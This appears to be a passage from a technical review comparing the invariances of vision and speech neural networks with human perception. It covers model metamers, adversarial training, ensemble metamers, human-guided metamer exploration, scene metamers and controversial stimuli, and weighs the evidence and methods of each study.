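Training treats x and x′ as two versions of the same picture, so the method needs no labels. With ε set to 1 on CIFAR-10, the network trained this way had the highest alignment in the early and middle parts of training, ahead of the best supervised network with adversarial training. Removing colour changes from the augmentation had little effect on alignment, although they are important for SimCLR's accuracy.

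The lead over supervised training did not last throughout training, and the evidence for it comes from LPIPS, because the surveys of people covered only supervised networks. Ordinary self-supervised networks failed in the experiments by Feather and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the lead comes mostly from the adversarial pictures rather than the contrastive loss. A recognition test with people on the adversarial version of SimCLR would be the natural next step.

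Another result shows why relying on LPIPS here is risky. An ImageNet ResNet50 trained with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, scored 0% with or without augmentation. But people found the metamers of a ResNet50 adversarially trained with the same norm and radius significantly easier to recognise than a standard network's. The training that takes less compute may have been less effective, or LPIPS may have missed resemblances that people would see, as it did with other ImageNet networks.

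### Is robustness itself the cause?

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and their metamers more recognisable, so robustness might explain the improvement. Feather and colleagues measured the robustness of 26 vision networks as their accuracy under attack, averaged over two kinds of norm ball and divided by their accuracy on ordinary pictures. More robust networks tended to have more recognisable final-stage metamers (ρ = 0.73). The correlation for 17 speech networks was 0.63.

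Most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Two clusters, one high on both measures and one low on both, would produce a strong correlation even if the measures were unrelated within each cluster. The measures had no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained speech networks alone.

The weak correlation mentioned earlier among adversarially trained vision networks (0.31, P = 0.099) comes from 25 networks in RobustBench, a public collection used to compare defences against adversarial attacks. The networks varied widely in robustness and recognisability. With 25 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.4 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a modest relationship remains possible, though a strong one looks unlikely.

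Results from the CIFAR-10 networks that Nanda and colleagues trained support the same conclusion. The adversarially trained VGG16 and DenseNet121 had similar accuracy under attack (48.4% and 52.9%), but their scores from people in the two-choice task differed by 60 percentage points.

Feather and colleagues' comparison of two modified AlexNets, described at the start, is a more direct test. LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet, whose first stage is modelled on the visual cortex, were both more robust than the standard AlexNet, and their robustness did not differ significantly under any attack in the main comparison. LowpassAlexNet still had a large advantage in recognition (partial η² above 0.79), which came mostly from the intermediate stages.

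This can happen because the two tests detect opposite mismatches, so a network can pass either one and fail the other.

Suppose an input has three numbers, and people see a bird if the first two are both positive. They don't notice small changes to the third. The original input is (5, 5, 0), and an attacker can move it by a distance of at most 1.

| Numbers the network represents | It answers "bird" if | Resists the attack | People recognise every metamer |
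|---|---|---|---|
| First | the first is positive | Yes | No |
| First and second | both are positive | Yes | Yes |
| All three | the second is positive, and so is the first plus 100 times the third | No | Yes |

The network that represents only the first number is robust, because no allowed change makes a 5 negative. But one of its metamers is (5, −5, 0), which people don't see as a bird. Adding the second number to the representation removes this metamer without affecting robustness. The network that represents all three numbers has no misleading metamers, but changing the third number to −0.1 makes it misclassify the input, since 5 − 10 is negative.

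Adversarial training directly penalises only the kind of error in the last row, so its effect on metamers is a useful side effect that greater robustness won't necessarily increase. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about the training procedure, not robustness as such, makes the metamers more recognisable, but their experiments don't identify what.

### Unfamiliar pictures and brain recordings

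Robustness can also mean handling kinds of images absent from training. Feather and colleagues measured this with two benchmarks, ImageNet-C and a collection by Geirhos and coworkers that includes line drawings and silhouettes. Across 26 vision networks, scores on these benchmarks did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the networks' final-stage metamers (ρ = −0.16 and −0.17).

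These benchmarks test whether a network recognises pictures that people can usually recognise. Like adversarial examples, they mainly reveal changes that people ignore and the network doesn't. Training on much larger datasets has improved results on such pictures, but the networks trained this way still had late-stage metamers that people could not recognise. A developer who relied on these benchmarks could therefore see steady progress even if the network still ignored just as many changes that people notice.

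Comparing networks with brain recordings doesn't distinguish the successful changes from the unsuccessful ones well either. None of the correlations between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it predicted brain responses was significant. The vision networks predicted brain responses fairly similarly, even though people recognised some networks' metamers far more easily than others'. Measurement noise would still have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.92 for the highest visual area, so it doesn't explain the weak relationship.

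For the speech networks, the researchers repeated the analysis by checking whether pairs of sounds that evoke similar activity in the brain also evoke similar activations in the network. This method doesn't fit a formula to predict each brain response, but it led to much the same conclusions. A network's brain score is therefore little help in choosing a training method that makes its invariances more like people's.

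### Transformers, image-text training and human similarity judgements

Few experiments of this kind have tested newer architectures and training data with people. The main evidence is still the earlier experiment by Feather and colleagues, which included a vision transformer and two CLIP networks. Their late-stage metamers were no more recognizable to people than those of the other networks, so neither a transformer architecture nor image-text training is enough to make a network's invariances match people's.

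Tausani and colleagues applied Stretch-and-Squeeze to a standard vision transformer and to one of the same design trained with CLIP. Other networks classified the resulting pictures poorly when the search had stretched the pixels, and better when it had stretched a middle or late layer. They were slightly but consistently more accurate on pictures made from the CLIP version. No people judged these pictures. Adversarially trained observer networks are reasonable substitutes for human judges because their accuracy closely followed people's in the ResNet50 experiment, but nobody has checked whether that also holds for pictures made from transformers.

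Researchers can also apply adversarial training to image-text networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) evaluates such networks on NIGHTS and BAPPS, two collections of human judgements about which of two pictures is more like a third. Adversarial training improved performance on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Architecture also mattered, though not consistently. One version with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, did better than two transformers of similar size on NIGHTS but was slightly less robust on BAPPS.

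A more direct approach is to train networks on human similarity judgements, as Lukas Muttenthaler and coworkers did in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). Nobody appears to have tested whether people can recognise metamers from networks fine-tuned in this way, or from adversarially trained CLIP networks.

A network can agree well with people about similarity and still have different invariances. The imaginary network that detects only cats' tails could judge two cats to be more alike than a cat and a truck, as people do, even though its metamers need no ears. Similarity judgements would reveal this difference only if the pictures included cats with ears but no tail, or a tail but no ears.

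Feather and colleagues expect more from generative models, which estimate how probable an input is for a given class or other hidden cause. A good generative model of birds would give static a very low probability, so it would be less likely to classify static as a bird. Early results on small tasks are encouraging, but at the time of their study, no generative model could recognise objects as well as people at a realistic scale.

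## Are the invariances that networks share also the ones people have?

STIR compares what two networks ignore, while the recognition experiments compare what a network and a person ignore. Feather and colleagues combined the two comparisons by testing each network's metamers on other networks as well as on people. This helps to show whether a metamer that people can't recognise reflects an invariance that networks generally share or one peculiar to the network that produced it.

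### Giving one network's metamers to the others

The experiment used 29 vision networks and 17 speech networks. The researchers took each network in turn as the source and gave the metamers from each of its stages to all the other networks of the same kind. People had tried to recognise the same pictures and sounds, and the vision networks chose from the same 16 categories as people did. The score for a stage is the average accuracy of the other networks.

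Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 or from three self-supervised versions of it. They did significantly better with metamers from the adversarially trained versions (P < 0.0001 for both comparisons). They also recognised metamers from LowpassAlexNet, which smooths its signals before subsampling, better than those from the standard AlexNet or VOneAlexNet. This improvement occurred at the intermediate stages, where smoothing had also helped people recognise the metamers. Adversarial training also made speech metamers easier for other networks to recognise, with perturbations to either the waveform (P = 0.011) or the cochleagram (P < 0.001).

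Feather and colleagues found that the networks' average accuracy closely followed people's across 219 stages of the vision networks and 144 stages of the speech networks. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.86, apparently for vision and speech respectively, with P < 0.001 for both.

### What the failures imply

A metamer differs from its original in ways that the source network ignores. If a second network classifies the original correctly but gives the metamer a different class, it must have responded to the difference, because identical representations would have led to the same class. If most other networks and people also fail to recognise the metamer, the invariance seems peculiar to the source network. Feather and colleagues call this an idiosyncratic invariance, and they conclude that such invariances account for much of the mismatch between networks and people.

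They use the same reasoning to explain the effect of adversarial training. If the training had given each network new invariances of its own, its metamers would have been no easier for other networks to recognise. They were easier, so the training probably removed some idiosyncratic invariances, but it didn't remove all the invariances that people lack.

High accuracy is harder to interpret than failure, because a network can classify a metamer correctly even when its representation has changed considerably. Success therefore doesn't show that the network shares the source network's invariance. This makes the experiment better evidence that the networks' mismatches with people differ than that the invariances the networks share are human-like.

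### Could the correlation come from how degraded the pictures are?

Early-stage metamers are nearly identical to the originals, while many late-stage ones look like static. Almost any two observers would do well on the near-copies and badly on the ones that look like static, which by itself produces a strong correlation between their scores across stages.

For example, suppose each of three successive stages has 100 metamers. People recognise 95, 50 and 10 of them, and other networks recognise 90, 50 and 12. The correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.99, but the 50 middle-stage metamers that people recognise could be the 50 that the networks get wrong.

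Depth can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training and smoothing made metamers from the same stage of the same architecture easier for both people and networks to recognize. But metamers from adversarially trained networks also look less noisy, so the amount of visible damage could still explain why both groups improved.

One way to check would be to blur photographs or add noise to them until people recognised them about as often as the metamers. If networks also recognised both sets equally often, the correlation might only mean that damaged pictures are hard for everyone. One could also compare people and networks on individual metamers from a single stage. Part of the data for this already exists, because in one experiment with AlexNet, Feather and colleagues collected enough answers to test whether two groups of people found the same pictures hard.

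The number of stages also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. All 17 speech networks are versions of CochCNN9 or CochResNet50, and at least 22 of the 29 vision networks are versions of ResNet50 or AlexNet. Successive stages of one network are related too, so the 219 and 144 points are far from independent.

None of this weakens the observation that a standard ResNet50 treats a picture that looks like static as the original photograph, while networks with closely related designs generally don't. But the correlation doesn't prove that people and the other networks fail to recognize such pictures for the same reason.

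### Faults that many networks share

Networks trained on similar data could share invariances that people lack, and this experiment could easily miss them. For example, suppose that people recognise a cat by its ears, tail and whiskers, and that neither of Jones's imaginary ear and tail networks responds to whiskers.

Suppose one network recognises cats only by their ears and another only by their tails. A metamer of the ear network has a cat's ears but an arbitrary tail and whiskers. The tail network fails to recognise it because the tail is wrong, and people fail partly because the whiskers are wrong. This result correctly suggests that the ear network has an idiosyncratic invariance to changes in the tail, but it hides the fact that both networks are also invariant to changes in the whiskers, which people are not.

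The correlation can't rule out shared faults either. If other networks were always 20 percentage points more accurate than people, the correlation would be perfect, even though the networks consistently recognised pictures that people didn't. To detect shared faults, researchers would have to look at the difference between the two accuracies, especially for metamers that most networks recognise and most people don't.

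Such a difference is most likely to appear in the speech networks. Metamers from the standard CochResNet50 transferred to other networks better than those from the standard ResNet50, and Feather and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the speech networks begin with the same cochleagram. Anything the cochleagram discards is lost to all 17 networks. It probably keeps what is needed to identify words, since people recognised early-stage metamers well, but the example shows how networks can share invariances because they share part of their design.

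A shared design doesn't always give networks the same invariances. Many image networks subsample without smoothing first. They probably have the same kind of fault without ignoring exactly the same changes. If they all confused the same patterns, smoothing the signals in AlexNet should have made little difference to how well the others recognised its metamers, but it made a clear difference.

Feather and colleagues propose using other networks to screen for metamers that people would not recognise, which would be much cheaper than recruiting participants. This should work for invariances specific to the tested network, but it would miss those that the screening networks share.

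### People might have private invariances too

If researchers could make metamers from one person's brain, other people might find them as unrecognisable as those from ResNet50. Idiosyncratic invariances would then be a normal feature of recognition systems, not something that separates networks from people. Feather and colleagues raise this possibility and note that it is hard to test.

Their main reply is that adversarial training and smoothing substantially reduced networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system can do without at least some of them. This doesn't show that people do without them, or that a system can avoid them entirely, since late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures or sounds in every network tested.

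Everyday experience doesn't settle the question. In a standard network, a random patch of static almost never has the same representation as a goldfinch, and finding one that does takes a search of thousands of steps. Nobody can yet run that search on a brain, so such patches might exist for individual people too, even though nobody seems to see a goldfinch in static that looks meaningless to everyone else.

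People can differ in what they ignore. For example, two colours that look the same to a colour-blind person can look different to most other people, but this difference is far too small to make static look like a bird.

The reply is therefore weak evidence about people. The objection is also limited, because it affects only how to explain the result. A standard network still gives pictures that participants could not identify the same representation as a picture of a goldfinch, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the network, whether or not brains have private invariances.

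### Metamers matched to several networks

Lukas and colleagues studied idiosyncratic invariances differently, by making ensemble metamers, which match the original's representation in several networks at once. If one network's peculiarities make its metamers unrecognisable, matching a second network as well should correct for many of those peculiarities. In the cat example, a metamer for both networks must have a cat's ears and tail.

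The search starts from a grey picture with faint noise. For ten steps, it adjusts the picture to bring its representation in one network closer to the original's. It then does the same for the next network, cycling through the set for 40,000 steps in total. It measures the match with the same relative distance as Feather and colleagues. The photographs came from the 16-category collection used in earlier experiments with people. The researchers matched layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

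All the sets produced recognisable metamers at the early layer. The table gives the late-layer results. "Robust" networks are those trained to resist perturbations, in most cases adversarial ones.

| Set | Networks | Appearance | Recognition by other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single convolutional | VGG19 | Unrecognisable | Low |
| Single transformer | ViT-B | Unrecognisable | Low |
| Convolutional | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50, ResNet18 | Recognisable, with some noise | High |
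| Robust convolutional | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet18 | Clear, with a checkerboard pattern | High |
| Transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S | Neither natural nor recognisable | Low |
| Robust transformers | Robust versions of the same four | Clear and natural | Low |

No people judged the pictures, so the descriptions of them are the researchers' own. The recognition score is the share of metamers that a network outside the set put in the same class as the source, averaged over about 25 networks. The researchers also used nine automatic measures of image quality, including LPIPS.

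Lukas and colleagues justify using networks as judges by citing the close relation between human and network recognition that Feather and colleagues found. That relation is least reliable for judging ensemble metamers, because an ensemble metamer removes many of the idiosyncratic invariances and leaves mostly those the networks share. If both the ear network and the tail network ignore whiskers, their joint metamer still has arbitrary whiskers. Another network that ignores whiskers would still classify it as a cat, so only a person could reveal the fault.

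The scores are another reason for caution. The judges' average accuracy was 47.7% for early-layer metamers, 54.7% for middle-layer ones and 41.9% for late-layer ones. The late-layer score is an improvement on the team's previous experiments, where it was usually below 20%. But people normally recognise early-layer metamers easily, and the networks still failed on about half of them. The researchers acknowledge that small changes can mislead the judging networks even when a person can clearly identify the picture.

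The robust transformers show the same disagreement more strikingly. Their metamers look natural and closely resemble the originals, yet other networks often misclassify them. If people can name the objects, the low score reflects a weakness in those other networks, not an invariance that people lack. The paper's conclusion that convolutional networks align better with human vision than transformers do therefore needs a test with people.

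It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from combining networks. The single convolutional network was VGG19, which wasn't in either convolutional ensemble, so the comparison changed the architectures as well as the number of networks. Comparing each ensemble with its individual members would isolate the effect of combining them.

In a second experiment, Lukas and colleagues drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks from a collection of 31 and made middle-layer metamers of 80 pictures. The average recognition score was 75.1%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the method doesn't depend on a few carefully chosen sets. They also report that including robust networks helped recognition and including transformers hurt it, but their table of effects contains no negative values, and its two largest values are for robust transformers.

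Even if people could recognise the ensemble metamers, the result would have two possible explanations. The networks might share invariances that people also have, such as tolerance of a change in lighting. Or they might share so few invariances that the search can do little except reconstruct the original.

For example, suppose a picture has ten numbers and each of four networks responds to a separate pair of them. A metamer for one network can have any values for the other eight numbers, while a metamer for all four networks can vary in only two. The ensemble metamer is therefore much closer to the original, although none of the networks has become more like a person. The robust ensembles' pictures resemble precise reconstructions, so the second reading is plausible. Measuring how much the metamers differ from their originals, as well as whether people can name them, would help distinguish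 the two readings.

### Do networks respond to the same changes?

A network's sensitivities are the changes it responds to, the complement of its invariances. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared these sensitivities in networks used to predict brain activity.

The researchers used scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. They studied three brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. For each of 14 networks, they fitted a standard linear formula to predict the response of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue. They also included several ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. All the resulting brain models predicted the responses about equally well.

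The team then altered each picture slightly to change a model's prediction as much as possible. The changes had an ℓ2 length of 5, which was too small for people to notice in a pilot experiment. Changes designed for a standard network strongly affected that network's predictions but had little effect on other networks. Changes designed for adversarially trained networks transferred somewhat better, mainly to other adversarially trained networks.

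A single change tests only one direction, so McNeal and Ratan Murty also compared all the directions in which small changes affect the predictions for 50 voxels. If r(x) is the list of 50 predicted responses to a picture x, a small change δ has roughly the effect

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + Jδ

where J is a table that gives the effect of each pixel value on each response. The directions to which the model is most sensitive can be calculated from J. The researchers measured how far two models' directions overlap in three ways, each on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). They compared the two most sensitive directions, checked how much of one model's most sensitive direction lies within the other's full set, and compared the two full sets.

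Overlap between standard networks was low by all three measures, and close to zero for the most sensitive directions. Adversarially trained networks overlapped more with each other, but only modestly with standard ones. Networks can therefore predict brain activity equally well even when their predictions are sensitive to largely unrelated changes to the picture.

Even so, two networks can share almost all of their invariances to small changes, if we count independent directions, while sharing none of their sensitivities. A typical input has 150,528 pixel values, and 50 responses can depend on at most 50 independent directions of small change, so each model ignores at least 150,478 directions. If two models have no sensitive directions in common, they still both ignore at least 150,428 of the same directions.

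The low overlap does show that each model largely ignores the changes to which the other responds most strongly. People didn't notice these changes either, so the model that ignores them is behaving like a person. A network differs from people here because it responds to changes that people and other networks ignore, whereas in the metamer experiments it differs because it ignores changes that people notice. Adversarial training seems to reduce both differences.

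The evidence that adversarial training increases shared sensitivity has an important weakness. The adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s and differed mainly in the strength of their training perturbations, while the standard networks had many different architectures. Some of the greater overlap may therefore come from the common architecture. It is plausible that the training itself also has an effect, because different architectures have high STIR scores with each other after adversarial training. Repeating this test with several adversarially trained architectures would settle the question more directly.

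McNeal and Ratan Murty also enlarged the changes until they had the same effect on each model's own predictions. Adversarially trained networks needed much larger changes, which were visible and meaningful. Changes meant to raise the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, while those meant to lower it removed face-like features. These changes also affected other networks more than random noise of the same size did.

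The researchers interpret this as a sign that adversarially trained networks have captured directions that the brain is sensitive to. So far, all the evidence comes from predicted responses. Experimenters could test the idea by showing people the altered pictures in a scanner and checking whether activity in the face area rises and falls as the networks predict.

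## Can the comparison start from human perception?

The recognition experiments leave open whether networks ignore what people ignore. Adversarial examples and corruptions address this question, but only for kinds of change that researchers chose in advance. A more general test would use human metamers, which are physically different inputs that look the same to a person. If researchers had a supply of them, the person would be the reference model and the network would be the target.

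### Colour matching

The classic human metamers are colours. A person looks at a test light and adjusts the amounts of three coloured lights until their mixture looks the same. Suppose a list s gives a light's energy at 31 wavelengths. The eye has three types of colour sensor, each of which adds up the energy with its own weights. If C is the table of these weights, with three rows and 31 columns, the lights s and s′ match when

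C s′ = C s

These are only three conditions on 31 numbers, so people ignore 28 of the 31 independent directions in which the light could change.

Colour matching is practical because the person has only three controls to adjust. A photograph given to ResNet50 has 150,528 values, and nobody can run representation inversion on a person. An experimenter could change one value at a time and ask whether the picture looked different. At six seconds per answer, testing every value once would take about 250 hours, and the answer would nearly always be no, since a change to a single value is usually too small to see.

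### Metamers for peripheral vision

Vision researchers have instead built models of what people fail to perceive, then tested the models' metamers on people. Freeman and Simoncelli (2010), in *Metamers of the ventral stream*, did this for crowding, which is difficulty identifying an object in peripheral vision when other objects are close to it. Their model averages texture-like features over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. When several letters fall in one region, the averages are not enough to identify any of them, and metamers of these groups contain jumbled, unidentifiable shapes.

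A scale factor, the diameter of a region divided by its distance from the centre of gaze, determines how much the model discards. With a factor of 0.5, a region 10 degrees away is 5 degrees wide. Freeman and Simoncelli found that the largest factor at which people could not tell the generated pictures apart was about 0.5. This matched the ratio for the regions that neurons in V2, an early area of the visual cortex, respond to.

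Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that participants in the earlier work compared the generated pictures only with each other. This comparison can't show whether the pictures look like the originals, since two patches of random noise are hard to tell apart but easy to tell from a photograph. Wallis and colleagues therefore included the originals. Their participants saw three pictures in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out.

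For ten photographs dominated by textures such as grass or gravel, people began to see the difference from the original at a scale factor of about 0.36. For ten photographs with more structure, such as faces and buildings, the estimate was 0.22 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27). The second estimate is extrapolated, because people could still tell these pictures from the originals at 0.25, the smallest factor the researchers could generate.

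The structured pictures also matched the model's features less closely, which could have made them easier to detect, but leaving out the four worst matches raised the estimate for structured pictures only to 0.24. If vision averages every scene in the same way, one photograph that people can tell from its supposed metamer is enough to refute a scale factor. A scale factor of 0.5 is therefore too large, and the model's metamers at that scale are not human metamers.

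### Letting a person's answers guide the search

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) try to find the limits of human perception without needing an accurate model of it first. Their method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration (MAME), starts from a photograph and changes it until a person notices. A network defines the directions of change, and the person's answers determine how far each change can go.

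The network was a ResNet50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3. At three of its layers, the researchers summarised each picture by a Gram matrix, a table that records which filters respond strongly in the same places. If F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k, then

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

For example, if one filter's activations at three positions are 1, 0 and 2 and another's are 3, 1 and 0, their entry in the table is 3. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both filters leaves the entry unchanged. A Gram matrix therefore describes a picture's textures but not its layout.

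The first layer has 64 filters, so its Gram matrix has 4,096 entries, far too many to test separately. The researchers computed the matrices of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used independent component analysis to find 100 statistically independent patterns of variation at each layer. They kept the three that explained the most variation. To alter a photograph, they chose a new target for its list of component values y:

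y_target = y_original + t e_p

Here t is the size of the change, and e_p is 1 for the chosen component and 0 for the others. A gradient search then adjusts the photograph's pixels over 50 steps to reach the target.

Eight people looked at a fixed point while the original and the altered picture appeared to one side for 200 milliseconds each, in random order. They then saw a third picture, identical to one of the first two, and said which one it matched. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and one mistake made it larger. The change settles at the size where two correct answers in a row have a probability of one half, so single answers are correct 70.7% of the time (0.707² ≈ 0.5). If people guess whenever they see no difference, they notice the change in about 41% of trials at this threshold, so a true metamer would need a smaller change.

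The experiment had 54 conditions, combining three layers, three components, two directions and three distances from the fixed point. Each participant completed 25 trials per condition, or 1,350 in total, over two days. The table gives the average thresholds, in standard deviations of the components across the 1,000 photographs.

| Layer | 4 degrees away | 8 degrees away | 12 degrees away |
|---|---|---|---|
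| First | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

People tolerated far larger changes in the first layer's components. The scales aren't fully comparable, because the components explain different shares of the variation at each layer. Kamao and colleagues therefore also used four image measures, including LPIPS, to compare the original pictures with the altered ones at the threshold where people noticed the change. Pictures altered along the first layer's components differed most from their originals on all four measures.

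### Why early layers can do well on one test and badly on the other

Any step along a component changes the network's representation, so an altered picture is no longer a metamer for the network. If people notice only large steps, the network responds to differences that they ignore. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the first layer's Gram matrices match human perception less well than the later layers' do.

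Early layers did best in the recognition experiments, but those experiments detect the opposite mismatch, where the network ignores changes that people notice. An early layer preserves nearly everything in a picture, so it ignores few of those changes, but it also registers many that people ignore.

However, the first layer's thresholds are large enough to call for caution. Among 1,000 values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, none can be more than about 31.6 from the mean. The test photographs started close to the mean, so an average change of 51 or more took them beyond any of the 1,000 photographs used to define the components. People may be insensitive to these changes, or the components may poorly describe how pictures vary. Kamao and colleagues acknowledge that human sensitivity to early features may depend more on the individual picture. If so, directions computed from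 many pictures would suit the first layer less well.

The thresholds are also averages over 614 photographs, a set the researchers made large to prevent participants from memorising any of them. A change that usually goes unnoticed may still be obvious in a particular photograph, much as worst-case STIR finds exceptions that are not visible in the average.

The thresholds also don't show how strongly a network responds to a change that people barely notice. To find out, researchers could run the threshold pictures through many networks and measure how far each representation moves. Kamao and colleagues have published their code and data, so this might not require new participants.

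### Metamers of a whole scene

*MAME* tests whether people can see a difference, but a person may also accept a changed picture as the same scene. *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) calls a generated picture a scene metamer if someone who has just looked at the original judges the two to be the same.

Their generator, MetamerGen, is based on Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures by removing noise step by step. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, computes two descriptions of the original picture to guide the generator. The first covers a 32 by 32 grid of patches, with every patch the person didn't look at directly set to zero. The second describes a blurred copy of the whole picture, as a stand-in for peripheral vision.

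Forty-five people completed 300 trials apiece. In each trial, they looked freely at a photograph until their gaze had rested on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 places. The screen then went blank for five seconds while MetamerGen produced a new version based on those places. A second picture, either the original or the new version, appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant answered "same" or "different".

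Participants accepted 29.4% of the generated pictures as the same. Twelve other people judged pictures generated from randomly chosen places and accepted 27.7% of them. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Basing the pictures on where a person had looked therefore did not make them noticeably more likely to be scene metamers.

A smaller experiment with ten people tested the two descriptions separately. Participants accepted 54.5% of pictures made from both, 45.8% of those made from the blurred copy alone, and 8.4% of those made from the places they had looked at alone. The general layout evidently matters more than a few accurate details.

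The same generator thus had an acceptance rate of 29.4% in one experiment and 54.5% in the other. Raina and colleagues suspect that the obviously wrong pictures in the second experiment made people more willing to call the better ones "same". They see some benefit in this because it gives more variation to explain. But it also makes the definition of a scene metamer depend on what else the participant has seen, which is a serious problem. The matching task in *MAME* is less vulnerable because every trial has a correct answer. For scene metamers, it would be safer to require that people accept the generated picture as often as the unchanged original.

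Raina and colleagues also looked for features that predicted people's answers. Similarity in pixel values did not predict them. People answered "same" more often when the two pictures had similar depth and when a version of AlexNet trained on blurred images represented them similarly, whether at an early, middle or late layer. They also answered "same" more often when the generated picture had stronger edges and textures. The best predictor was DreamSim, a measure of similarity fitted to human judgements, and the researchers interpret this as evidence that high-level meaning matters most.

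Together, these features explained only 3.9% of the variation in the answers. A low figure is expected because single yes-or-no answers are noisy, but most of what makes an image a scene metamer remains unexplained. (The paper gives DreamSim's contribution as 10%, which exceeds the total and is probably a misprint.) Because DreamSim was fitted to people's judgements, its success doesn't show that networks develop human-like invariances without such training.

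### Pictures on which two networks disagree

People can also decide between networks directly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generate pictures that two networks classify differently and ask people what they see. Nanda and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, but used them to compare how far a change moves two networks' representations.

Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The search starts from random noise and tries to increase the score

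c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the picture x containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and B gives 0.1 and 0.8, the score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. If B also saw a 7 and no 3, the score would be close to zero. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

Unlike an adversarial attack, the search doesn't have to assume a correct label, because at least one of the two networks must be wrong whatever people see.

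The first experiment compared nine models, including neural networks, trained on MNIST digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial pictures, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, and 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in every picture, so they could also report several digits or none. The second experiment compared seven models on CIFAR-10. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial and 60 ordinary pictures. Golan and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and people's ratings.

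When both models were ordinary classifiers, the controversial pictures usually looked meaningless, which was evidence against both models. The best model for digits was generative, with a separate network for each digit that estimated how probable the picture would be if it showed that digit. Its advantage remained when the search started from real digits instead of noise. On CIFAR-10, the best model was a hybrid, trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable they are. Two adversarially trained networks came next.

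The results partly support Feather and colleagues' expectation that generative models would have more human-like invariances, but on ordinary digits the generative model predicted people's ratings worse than the standard classifiers did. On the controversial CIFAR-10 pictures alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did.

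A metamer test shows what one network ignores at a chosen layer, while a controversial picture shows only that two networks give different answers. If people see a 7 and network B answers "3", B may have missed something that people notice or responded to a faint pattern that people ignore. Controversial pictures also can't reveal faults that both networks share, because a picture isn't controversial if both networks give the same wrong answer.

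### What each method can find, and what it costs

For each method, the table gives the number of human responses in one main experiment. A response is a name, a match, a same-or-different answer or a full set of ratings for one picture.

| Method | Human responses | What it can find | What shapes the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming model metamers (first vision experiment) | 22 × 400 = 8,800 | Changes that a network ignores and people notice | The starting noise and the search |
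| *MAME* | 8 × 1,350 = 10,800 | Changes that people ignore and the guiding network registers | The network, layers and components that define the directions |
| Scene metamers | 45 × 300 = 13,500 | Changes that people accept in a remembered scene | The generator and its two descriptions of the original |
| Controversial stimuli (CIFAR-10) | 60 × 480 = 28,800 | Which models' decisions are closer to people's | The set of models and the search |

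*MAME* comes closest to starting from human perception, but it tests only 18 directions, all defined by one network. A change that this network ignores doesn't affect any of the network's components, so the search isn't directed toward it. *MAME* therefore can't replace the recognition test, which looks for such changes. *MAME* could be repeated with directions defined by a different network. If the thresholds stayed similar, they would be better evidence about people.

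Scene metamers can change in many more ways at once, but MetamerGen tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so it would rarely test whether people and networks treat static differently. Raina and colleagues also left out photographs with people, printed text or clocks, because the generator often draws them badly.

The methods also differ in how much new work each additional network requires. Naming tests need new metamers and new human answers for every network. Controversial stimuli need new pictures for every pair of networks, and with 1,000 classes there are 999,000 ways to assign two different classes to one pair. Golan and colleagues suggest testing only a sample of these. Researchers don't have to repeat measurements of what people ignore for each network, so they could use the same threshold pictures from *MAME* to test networks built after the participants gave their answers.
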